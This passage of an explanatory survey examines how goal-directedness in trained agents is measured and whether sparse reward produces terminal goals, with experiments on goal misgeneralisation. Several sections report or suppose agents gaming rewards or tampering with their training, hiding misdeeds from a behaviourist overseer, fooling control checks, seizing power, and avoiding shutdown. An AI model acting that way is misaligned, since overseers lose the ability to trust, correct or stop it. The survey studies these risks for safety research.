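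The grid world has four coloured balloons, and each candidate goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching one of them and 0 everywhere else, so the reward functions are as sparse as possible. A device reacts only to its last move and what is in front of it, but there are still more than $10^{14}$ possible deterministic devices. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of several paths, so a lower number means a better explanation.

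| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours the agent hypothesis by about 900 to 1. The inefficient path favours it by about 100,000 to 1, despite 30 wasted steps, because a long and difficult route provides more evidence. For the circling path, the agent hypothesis does worse than random guessing, which would score 34.7.

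Another path led toward one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The device hypothesis scored 64.5 and the agent hypothesis 92.1, where lower is better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent hypothesis scored 30.3. An agent with a goal can therefore look like a device if the observer's idea of an agent is too narrow. The same error can occur if the agent's goal isn't among those the observer considers, and this test considered only four.

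A longer list of devices creates the opposite problem. If the list includes every possible program, some of the devices are planners with built-in goals. Describing an agent as a device then takes only a fixed number of extra bits, which weakens the distinction between the two. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. They also accept that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's prior assumptions.

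### Complexity instead of sparsity

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes a definition that uses the complexity of the goal directly. Let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $x$. As Xu and Rivera present the definition, the agency of a policy is

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,\,M}\left[\,\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U, M)\right]$$

where $U$ is a utility function, $M$ is a universal computer that determines the agent's prior beliefs, and the minimum covers all policies $\pi'$ that do at least as well as $\pi$ by that utility function and those beliefs. A policy scores highly if a short description of a goal and beliefs explains performance that only a long program could match. If the goal and beliefs take 200 bits and the shortest program that does as well takes 5,000, the score is at least 4,800.

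This definition directly addresses the argument that every policy maximises something. The utility function that rewards $\pi$ for behaving like $\pi$ takes about as many bits to describe as $\pi$ itself, so the difference between the two description lengths is close to zero. Sparsity is a cruder way to handle the same problem because it doesn't always match description length. For example, "be at an even-numbered position" is a simple goal, but it rewards half the states in a corridor. Five rewards at arbitrary places in a huge maze are sparse but take many bits to list.

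A policy's score under Kosoy's definition can never be much higher than the length of its shortest program. "Always go right" has a very short program, so it has almost no agency by this definition, however reliably it reaches position 5. Xu and Rivera's ratio gives the same policy a high score in the corridor with two exits. To score high under Kosoy's definition, behaviour must be complicated in itself but simple to explain by a goal.

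No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, so nobody can calculate $g$ for a real neural network. Much of the theory is also unfinished. Kosoy expects randomly generated policies to score low but has not proved it. The natural candidates for an agent's goal are the utility functions that come closest to the maximum, but they may not agree with one another. Kosoy conjectured that they essentially agree for an ideal agent with known beliefs, but later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions may be true.

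### Later measures for language models

Most of these measures partly confuse wanting something with being able to get it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability. They give a language model a task and compare its return $R_\pi$ with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities $c$:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

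A model scores 1 if it performs the task as well as its abilities allow, even if that performance is poor. To estimate this maximum, the evaluation tests the model on each part of the task separately, then simulates how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it did separately.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower and could measure each block any number of times, with an error of about 10% each time. Models took fewer measurements in this task than when they only had to estimate a block's height. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little.

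The method needs no assumption about sparse rewards, but the experimenter has to supply the goal. It measures how fully a model applies itself to a given task, so it can't be used to identify a goal that the model acquired in training. A low score could mean that the model is only weakly directed towards any goal, or that it is pursuing a different one.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to attempts to measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their arguments is that goals have no natural level of detail. A player who wants to win a tennis match and one who wants to win it within a certain time may play identically, so it is unclear which goal to score. The widening goal region on the cliff grid shows this problem, since one policy can score 18.9 for the goal as the designer wrote it and 35.4 for another utility function. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model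 fits a system, and is not a property of the system itself. Researchers can still compare two agents using the same model, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings.

Some researchers recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) still evaluates agents in terms of goals but adds two kinds of evidence. It changes the environment in controlled ways to see whether a language-model agent's behaviour still fits the goal, and it probes the agent's internal representations. Probing could distinguish an agent that calculates distances from one that uses a lookup table, even if both always behave identically.

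## Arguments over whether sparse reward produces networks with terminal goals

Measures of goal-directedness apply to existing policies, but a designer would like to know before training whether a sparse reward function makes a network with a terminal goal more likely. The designer can't determine this from the mathematics of optimal policies. In the corridor, a reward at position 5 alone has the same optimal policy as a dense reward that penalises every step left. If one of them more often produces a network that pursues position 5 for its own sake, the difference must come from how training selects among networks that behave alike. Most arguments about this are informal, but several lead to testable predictions.

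### Leaving the means open

The forum writer porby argues that sparsity matters, using the example of training a two-legged robot to climb a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. The robot could be rewarded only for completing the climb, or it could be rewarded at every step for how it moves, down to the placing of its toes. If training with the single reward somehow succeeded, porby sees little reason to expect a normal gait. The robot might instead exploit a flaw in the physics simulator to launch itself across the landscape. The step-by-step reward rules out most solutions of this kind.

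A distant reward also forces the agent to do many things for the sake of something later. In *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, porby calls the degree to which a model acts this way "instrumentality". An agent that needs thousands of steps to reach its first reward has to learn a policy made almost entirely of intermediate steps. A language model that learns to predict the next token is at the other extreme. Training grades each prediction immediately, so the model gains nothing by preparing the outside world for a later prediction.

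In *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, porby describes next-token prediction as an objective that covers an enormous range of situations, grades every output and is complete as soon as the output appears. If a model trained on it values anything, it values giving a certain output in a certain context. It can do that immediately, so it has no more distant outcome to work towards.

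Many cases fall in between. If a critic scores a long passage the model has written, and the later scores also count towards the earlier tokens, the early tokens become partly a means to the later ones. If the model has to collect clues and fight monsters before it can make each prediction, nearly everything it does is instrumental, although the final objective is still a correct prediction.

This argument is about how tightly the reward constrains behaviour, and a denser reward does not always constrain it more. Potential-based shaping can give a different reward at every step and still leave all 20 shortest routes across the grid optimal. A reward for imitating one route would leave only that route optimal. Even then, the reward would not determine why a network follows the route, since it might do so in order to reach the far corner.

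porby accepts that a dense loss constrains behaviour much less outside the training data. A network could in principle contain an internal optimiser that predicts well in training and pursues something else afterwards. porby thinks this would be hard to produce by accident, because each stage of the optimiser's development would have to improve the predictions, and simpler ways to improve them would probably come first.

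Readers also objected that the behaviour a model imitates may itself be goal-directed. A model that could accurately imitate a conversation among ten clever people, at a thousand times human speed, could produce plans for changing the world. porby agrees that this would be dangerous even if the underlying predictor had no goals. Another reader asked why a network that imitates an agent trained by reinforcement learning should be any safer than the agent. The imitator receives dense feedback, but it learns to reproduce the agent's pursuit of a distant reward.

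The mountain example also describes training that would almost certainly fail. porby points out that practical algorithms can rarely learn from a very sparse and distant reward without guidance, such as shaping, a model of the world or the structure of the task. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go, explored freely, but only within the games. Real agents therefore come from training between very sparse and very dense reward, where the reward leaves some freedom and the guidance removes some of it. One participant in the discussion replied that guidance need not make the result predictable, since nobody can work out MuZero's chess strategies from its source code. porby agreed, and considers the optimiser's freedom more important than whether the method counts as reinforcement learning.

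porby expects models with low instrumentality to fail in unfamiliar situations mostly by producing nonsense, and rarely by competently pursuing a wrong goal. Suppose researchers compared densely and sparsely trained networks of equal ability. If both kinds pursued wrong goals equally often and equally well, that would count against porby's view. The networks would need equal ability because a weak agent can't pursue any goal competently.

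### Pressure towards one compact goal

A different argument is based on the length of a policy's description. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers when training will produce a "mesa-optimiser", a network that searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. Suppose a maze has 1,000 junctions with two choices at each. A list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits. A general search program with the objective "reach the exit" might take 300 bits, and it would also solve other mazes. If training favours short descriptions, it may produce the search program even when it uses only one maze.

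Variety adds to this pressure. The paper gives a toy model in which training has $P$ bits of optimisation power, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. The network will face $N$ situations that each need a completely different policy. Training can tune the network for each situation, or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a network that does $x$ bits of searching by itself in whatever situation it meets. The best amount of internal search is

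$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because training has to divide its tuning among all the situations. For example, let $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With 10 situations, the best network does 5 bits of search and gets about 1,000 bits of tuning for each situation. With 100 situations, it does 50 bits of search and gets 75 bits of tuning for each, and with 200 it uses only search.

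This formula does not include the density of the reward. A reward for every correct turn makes training easier, but the finished network doesn't receive the reward as an input, so it still has to find its way through a new maze. By this argument, a network that learned by imitating perfect solutions to a million mazes could also end up searching for exits. This conflicts with the idea that dense feedback makes internal goals unnecessary.

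Other pressures work against search. Training changes a network gradually, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place. A penalty on computing time favours ready-made rules over search. A network that does search may also have the wrong objective. In one of the paper's examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and only the lamp earns reward. A network whose objective is to have the lamp on will behave identically to one whose objective is to press the button. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but training selects networks by their behaviour, so it can't distinguish these two.

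The compression argument would lose support if researchers trained small networks on very varied tasks and found only collections of specialised rules inside them. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because there is no general, precise definition of an optimiser.

Thane Ruthenis goes further in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*. A wrapper-mind is an agent whose abilities all serve one fixed goal, an idea that critics such as nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, had attacked. Ruthenis argues in two steps:

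1. If training includes enough different environments, any collection of rules or substitute goals will fail in at least one of them. The only reliable way to do well everywhere is to represent the intended goal explicitly and pursue it.
2. If some environments offer very few resources, an agent that spends any of them on something else will fail there. Training will therefore weaken every other goal.

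Ruthenis means that the agent will want the natural goal behind the rewards, such as winning a race, rather than the reward signal itself. Ruthenis expects real training to fall short of this ideal and produce agents that pursue a substitute for that goal.

The second step depends on how much a side goal reduces the return. Ruthenis imagines a racing boat that circles once before winning. Winning reinforces the whole run, so the habit may survive, but training will only make the circle shorter. With discounting, any detour lowers the return, so training pushes the agent to drop it, though an agent trained without discounting could keep a harmless detour indefinitely.

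A critic in the discussion objected that Ruthenis combines the question of how an agent's motivation is organised with the question of what the agent aims at. The critic argued that a wrapper-mind with a goal other than the intended one could do well in every environment because it understands which behaviour training rewards and behaves that way. Adding environments would improve its knowledge of the intended goal without changing its own.

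The same critic pointed out that an agent's behaviour affects which rewards it receives. Suppose someone takes MuZero's trained chess policy and rewards it only for sending its king unprotected towards the enemy pawns. The policy has learned to avoid such positions, so it never receives the reward and does not change. This problem is worst when reward is sparse. Ruthenis conceded that the argument had not accounted for exploration, but suggested that any training capable of producing general intelligence would have to include a lot of it.

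Ruthenis's account implies that agents will pursue substitute goals less and less as their training becomes more varied. Evidence that this decline levels off would count against the account, but only if Ruthenis had said in advance how much variety is enough. Otherwise, as the critic complained, a defender can always answer that the training in a failed case wasn't varied enough.

### Reward as reinforcement

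Alexander Turner, who developed the theorems on power-seeking, rejects the assumption that an agent comes to want what training rewards. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. The argument covers policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. REINFORCE changes the network's weights $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

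$$\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient gives the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and the return $G_t$ determines how far to move in that direction. The formula does not require the network to represent reward.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network processes rubbish, bins and arm movements, so reward strengthens those computations. Later, the robot may learn that the button controls its training. Turner sees no reason for it to then press the button itself, since no reward has ever strengthened a plan to do so. A robot that cares about tidying would even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could change what the robot cares about.

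Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for high reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Convergence theorems guarantee an optimal policy for some algorithms, but only if the agent explores thoroughly, and a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

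On this account, a rare reward can reinforce mistakes along with correct actions. Suppose the agent in the corridor steps right, then left, then right five times, and receives its only reward at the end. REINFORCE makes all seven actions more likely, including the step left. That step gets more weight than the correct first step (0.590 against 0.531) because it is closer to the reward, so its return is discounted less. Going right comes to be favored only over many runs. If the reward were instead each action's advantage, the step left would immediately receive −0.139.

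Sparse reward therefore strengthens whatever successful runs have in common. If the agent starts in many places and arrives by many routes, the common feature is that the runs head for the goal. If it always takes the same route, the runs also share every turn, and the agent may learn only those turns. Frequent reward for a particular movement strengthens that movement, whatever it leads to. On Turner's account, sparse reward favours an outcome-directed policy only if the agent's successes are varied enough.

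How often reward arrives may also matter less than how often the network gets a useful update. PPO normally uses learned value estimates, so even a sparse reward function can strengthen many small habits, much as a dense one would.

Turner allows that some people care about reward itself, and that an agent with many different tasks might find thoughts about reward useful in all of them. Turner had also not analysed agents that start from a pretrained language model. The clearest evidence against Turner's account would be an agent that had never gained reward by tampering, yet abandoned its task for the reward as soon as it learned how to tamper.

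### Evolution and dense inner rewards

Evolution is Turner's main example of a selection process that doesn't instil its own criterion as a goal. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes, but people mostly want food, company and comfort. Reproduction is a sparse criterion because births are rare events in a person's life, whereas hunger and pain provide feedback all day.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, offer an explanation for the difference. They separate fitness $F$, which scores an agent's whole life, from the reward function $r$ that the agent learns from. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness,

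$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h_r)\big]$$

where $h_r$ is the life history of an agent that learns with reward function $r$ in a randomly chosen environment. Rewarding fitness directly is one of the options, so the best reward function can never do worse than that, and it may do better.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps, in a grid world like the one in Booth and colleagues' later study of reward design. Thirst prevented agents from eating, and only eating added to fitness. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, even though drinking added nothing to fitness. The best penalty was small, at 0.04. With a large penalty, agents could keep their thirst down at the expense of eating, and some of the reward designers in the later study wrote functions that had this effect.

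In another experiment, from *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues put a worm at the end of one of three short corridors. The agent couldn't see the worm until reaching it, and after each meal a new worm appeared in a different corridor. The agent planned as if its current observation contained all the relevant information, so it kept expecting food where it had eaten before. The researchers varied the weights on a reward for eating and a novelty reward for actions the agent had not taken recently.

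| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating, the agent usually got stuck and did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward function put most of its weight on novelty, which kept the agent searching. Potential-based shaping could not have solved this, because it would have left the agent's bad plan optimal.

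Singh and colleagues also tested whether a reward for play could help. Their agents lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, and food appeared in the boxes only during the second half. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent slightly more reward whenever it had just opened a box. Agents with this reward practised finding and opening boxes before there was any food, so they already knew how when it appeared.

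*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that later researchers also evolved dense inner rewards for simulated robots and Atari games. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that evolution must have produced inner preferences, because nature supplies no reward function.

Singh and colleagues attribute the benefit of inner rewards to the agents' limitations. An agent with unlimited time, a stable environment and an adequate view of it could learn the best behaviour from fitness alone. If this explanation is right, the benefit should shrink as agents live longer and observe more. *Risks from Learned Optimization* adds a computational reason. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of having children twenty years later, which takes much more computation than disliking pain.

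These experiments show that a sparse criterion can favour agents with many terminal drives, none of which is the criterion itself. They are weaker evidence about neural networks trained on a sparse reward, because Singh and colleagues selected reward functions and let each agent learn from the one it received, much as evolution selects the reward systems that brains learn from. Ordinary training adjusts the policy directly. It may still produce substitutes for the rewarded outcome, but it does not require the network to contain a reward function of its own.

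### What the reward function can detect

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also takes human drives as a model, but considers a reward function's density less important than what it depends on. He calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on the agent's actions and their consequences, not on the agent's thoughts. Almost all reward functions in use are behaviourist. Novelty bonuses are an exception when they depend on what the agent already knows.

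Under a behaviourist reward function, a penalty for stealing is equivalent to a penalty for getting caught stealing. Byrnes argues that a capable agent will learn to avoid getting caught and come to regard undetected theft as a good plan. More frequent reward doesn't help, because even if an overseer graded every visible action, a theft that looked like honest work would receive the same reward as honest work.

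Human compassion appears to work differently, because the thought of a distant person's suffering can be unpleasant even if nobody will ever know how one responded. Byrnes explains this with the simpler example of a spider. If the spider were unpleasant only while in view, people would learn to close their eyes. If predicting the spider is also unpleasant, they have a reason to deal with it. Reward then depends partly on beliefs and can arrive when nothing has happened outside the brain.

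Byrnes also distinguishes desires that concern only how things turn out from desires that concern what happens along the way. This distinction gives the timing of reward more importance. An agent could satisfy the desire "humans will end up in control" by seizing power and handing it back later, but "humans will remain in control" rules this out. A reward based solely on the final state can't distinguish seizing power and returning it from never seizing it. A reward that checks at every step who is in control could, but an agent could still deceive it if the check could only detect the appearance of control.

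Byrnes also warns that if training stops shaping an agent's desires early, they may fit the reward function poorly, but if it continues for too long, they may fit so well that the agent exploits every mistake in the function. People sometimes resist this shaping, for example when they refuse an addictive drug, however rewarding it would be, because they don't want to become addicts.

If an agent got its abilities mainly from reinforcement learning with behaviourist rewards and stayed honest when it was sure nobody could catch it, that would be evidence against Byrnes's prediction. Honest behaviour by language models that got their abilities mostly from pretraining is weaker evidence, because Byrnes limits the prediction to systems whose abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

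### Goals close to the selection criterion

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that goals close to whatever training selects for are plausible because they are simple, apply in every task and need no further reasoning about why to do well in training. An agent that did well only to serve some long-term plan would need that extra reasoning, which might fade if it never improved the agent's performance.

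Redwood Research describes several kinds of fitness-seeker. One wants a high reward for the whole episode. Another wants each action to have a high return, which strengthens that action in training. A third wants to influence how the AI behaves after deployment, even if that means giving up reward now.

If the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discounting, as is usual for language models, every action has the same return as the whole episode. The first two kinds of agent then behave identically, so training can't favour one over the other. Spreading reward over several steps is not necessarily enough to make them behave differently, because earlier actions still get credit for their later effects.

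An agent that cares about each action's return can behave differently from one that cares only about the final reward when individual actions have rewards of their own. Suppose an overseer adds a separate approval score to each action's return. If an action gains 0.5 in approval but lowers the final reward by 0.2, the first agent will take it and the second will not. Some training algorithms also limit how much any one action can change, which can create similar conflicts by accident.

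porby expects dense feedback to leave no room for goals beyond the output itself, while Redwood Research suggests that rewarding each action separately could produce an agent with a goal for each action. Such an agent might be safer, since seizing power with one action would be nearly impossible. The two views are closer when each action is a single token, because Redwood Research doubts that a network could reason much about returns at that scale.

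Redwood Research reports signs of something like reward-seeking in current models. Turner did not expect reward to become an agent's main motive, and these signs are some evidence against that view. They are still consistent with Turner's proposed mechanism, in which reward strengthens the thoughts that are active when it arrives. A pretrained language model has already learned about grades and tests, so thoughts about the score may be active at that point, and training can then strengthen them.

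Redwood Research proposes looking for reward-seekers with what it calls honest tests. Developers would give a model real control over its own training inside an isolated system, tell it the truth about this, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that cared only about the current episode should do so, even if it knew that the developers would then not release it. If the model believed the offer and declined, that would be evidence against this motive, but not against a desire for later influence, because an agent with that desire would also decline to avoid being replaced.

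## What trained agents pursue outside their training conditions

During training, different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a coin lies at position 5 of the corridor in every episode, and touching it earns the only reward. An agent that seeks the coin, one that seeks the right-hand end, and one that simply moves right will all take the same steps and collect the same reward.

A test has to create a situation where these goals lead to different actions. If the coin is at position 1 and the agent starts at position 3, the agent that seeks the coin goes left and the other two go right. A door in the end wall would distinguish the other two, because only the agent that simply moves right would walk through it.

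*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used such tests to give the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The paper distinguishes this from a failure to transfer skills, as when an agent gets stuck after the coin is moved. An agent that misgeneralises its goal can still dodge every obstacle, but it heads to the wrong place. Formally, an agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but Orseau and colleagues' method still classes it as an agent rather than a device.

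Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led straight to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, compared with 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation is intractable for large environments, so the researchers judged their trained networks by observing their behaviour.

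### A coin at the end of every level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

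Even an agent that can't see coins will bump into some of them. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such an agent would miss the coin, and their trained agents missed it less often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later test in which a standard agent beat a similar baseline by only 3.63%, which may be just because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels largely fixed the problem by making agents go for the coin much more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to collect them anywhere. Reward was equally sparse in all these experiments, since agents were rewarded only for touching the coin, so the difference in what they learned came from where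 the coins were placed.

Langosco and colleagues also let agents pass through the end wall. Agents reached the wall in 114 episodes, and every time they went through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of PPO that estimates values, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. A researcher inferring the agent's goal from its value estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall.

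### Corners, colours and keys

In another experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within progressively larger regions around the corner. The agents generalised better as the region grew, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. CoinRun may have needed less variety because an agent running right passes close to many of the coins, while a mouse often has to leave its route to reach the cheese.

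The reward can also leave it unclear which feature of an object matters. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward is equally consistent with seeking yellow things and seeking lines, so either choice is wrong only relative to what the designer intended.

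Their last game is the most relevant to terminal and instrumental goals. An agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return.

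Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because it picked up keys more often than it opened chests. They expect learned substitute goals to be generally denser than the intended goal, for the reasons Singh and colleagues gave in their work on intrinsic rewards. The reward function gave nothing for collecting keys, so if the agent did value them for their own sake, training had turned a means of opening chests into an end.

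The agent may simply have collected the extra keys out of habit, since every key was useful in training and it had never had a reason to leave one behind. But it sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory, which is hard to explain as part of a plan to open chests.

### Inside a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project Turner supervised, examines one of these maze networks in detail. The network has 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always in the top right 5-by-5 region, and reaching it gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode.

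The network steered a mouse through 10,000 random mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. In 5,239 of these runs, the cheese was outside the training region and the paths to the cheese and to the corner separated at some point, called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of those 5,239 runs. In others it went to the corner, and in a few it went to neither.

Three distances predicted, with 82.4% accuracy, whether the mouse would reach the cheese. It was more likely to do so if the cheese was close to the top right corner, a few steps through the maze from the decision square, or close to that square in a straight line. Straight-line distance should not matter to an agent whose only goal is to reach the cheese quickly, because walls may block the way. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it.

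The evidence that the straight-line distance to the decision square has this effect is weak. Accuracy falls only to 81.7% when that distance is left out of the model. Mini and colleagues also fitted the same model to 13 networks trained with corner regions between 3 and 15 squares wide. In four of them, this distance had no effect or a small effect in the opposite direction. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

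The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of these had high activations where the cheese was. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones from a different maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

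The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

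The network therefore represents the location of the cheese and uses it to choose actions. An observer could not have established this from the network's behaviour in training. The experiments don't show that it plans a route or compares outcomes, since competing attractions to the cheese and the corner would explain the results just as well.

### Goals that are compatible with training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to draw conclusions about how an agent will behave in new situations without knowing which goal it has learned. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions were optimal in every state it visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

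Under this definition, the density of the original reward function affects the training-compatible goal set only by changing the agent's behaviour. A sparse and a dense reward function that lead to the same policy and the same visited states have identical training-compatible goal sets.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of the training-compatible goals. They then consider a new state where one action shuts the agent down, and assume that the agent can't get from there back to any state it saw in training. Rewards in the new states didn't affect its behaviour in training, so swapping them gives another training-compatible goal.

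Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the learned reward for the shutdown state, which the agent receives once. Let $r_x$ be the reward for some state $x$ that the agent can revisit forever, and $V_x$ the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. Shutting down can be optimal only if

$$\gamma\, r_{\text{off}} \ge \gamma\, V_x\, r_x$$

If $V_x$ is greater than 1 and no reward is negative, $r_{\text{off}}$ must be larger than $r_x$. Swapping the two rewards then makes going to $x$ better than shutting down. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has a different counterpart for every such state $x$, and that counterpart favours going to $x$. With $n$ of these states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

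For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent can remain in $x$ once it gets there. $V_x$ is then greater than 1 if $x$ is at most 22 steps away. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

The assumption that rewards are never negative matters because an agent that had learned to dislike every step would lose more by visiting $x$ repeatedly than by shutting down. It would be like the agent that falls down a hole to escape a penalty of 1 per step.

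Turner objects that real networks do not seem to learn goals chosen at random from those compatible with training. Such a goal can assign any reward to situations outside training. For example, it could reward reaching the cheese during training and the bottom left square afterwards. If each square of a 100-square maze were equally likely to have the highest reward, the cheese would be on that square in only one maze in a hundred. The trained network usually went to the cheese or the corner, which is strong evidence against a random choice of goal.

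Before seeing how the network generalised, Turner predicted that it would tend to go to the top right region and search harder for cheese once there. This prediction follows from the view that reward strengthens whatever led to it. Another participant replied that the network's behaviour might still be optimal for some reward function. Turner's team had suggested one that rewards being near the corner and gives a bonus for the cheese, assuming the network doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. Turner answered that one can nearly always find such a function after seeing the behaviour, and that the real test is whether an assumption predicts behaviour in advance.

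Krakovna agreed that the set alone can't predict how a network will generalise, but argued that it can still predict a tendency to seek power. That conclusion needs more support if learned goals are not random. Goals related to cheese and corners may also favour avoiding shutdown, but the proportion $n/(n+1)$ does not apply to them. Turner also thinks power-seeking is reasonably likely, but for other reasons.

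*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies another limit on such predictions. It accepts that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but proves that an agent's possible options cannot all be ranked by power or by any other widely useful goal. Knowing that agents tend to seek power therefore often doesn't help predict what they will do. It is more useful when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

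### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent's goals can also depend on what it learned before its current task. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and every other step gave −0.1, so the reward was sparse. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained 96 copies of these agents on a second object. Afterwards they had every agent choose between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24. Some of the objects had a colour or shape the agents had never seen.

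Training did not require these choices to be consistent, but they mostly were. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B was the logistic function of A's score minus B's. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

The agents showed this form of coherence, which allows for randomness, in situations outside their training. But it is limited evidence of goal-directedness, because an agent that simply moved towards whatever looked most like its training object would also choose consistently. Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in Langosco and colleagues' test with the yellow gem. Both studies used convolutional networks and PPO, so the preferred feature probably depends on the particular shapes and colours.

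Features of the first object often kept their value after training on the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the feature values until the rewarded object reaches a fixed total. Suppose this total is 4 and the agent learns about all features equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A blue cross then starts with a value of 2 from its shape, so training on it adds only 1 each to blue and cross.

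| Training | Red | Blue | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Blue cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

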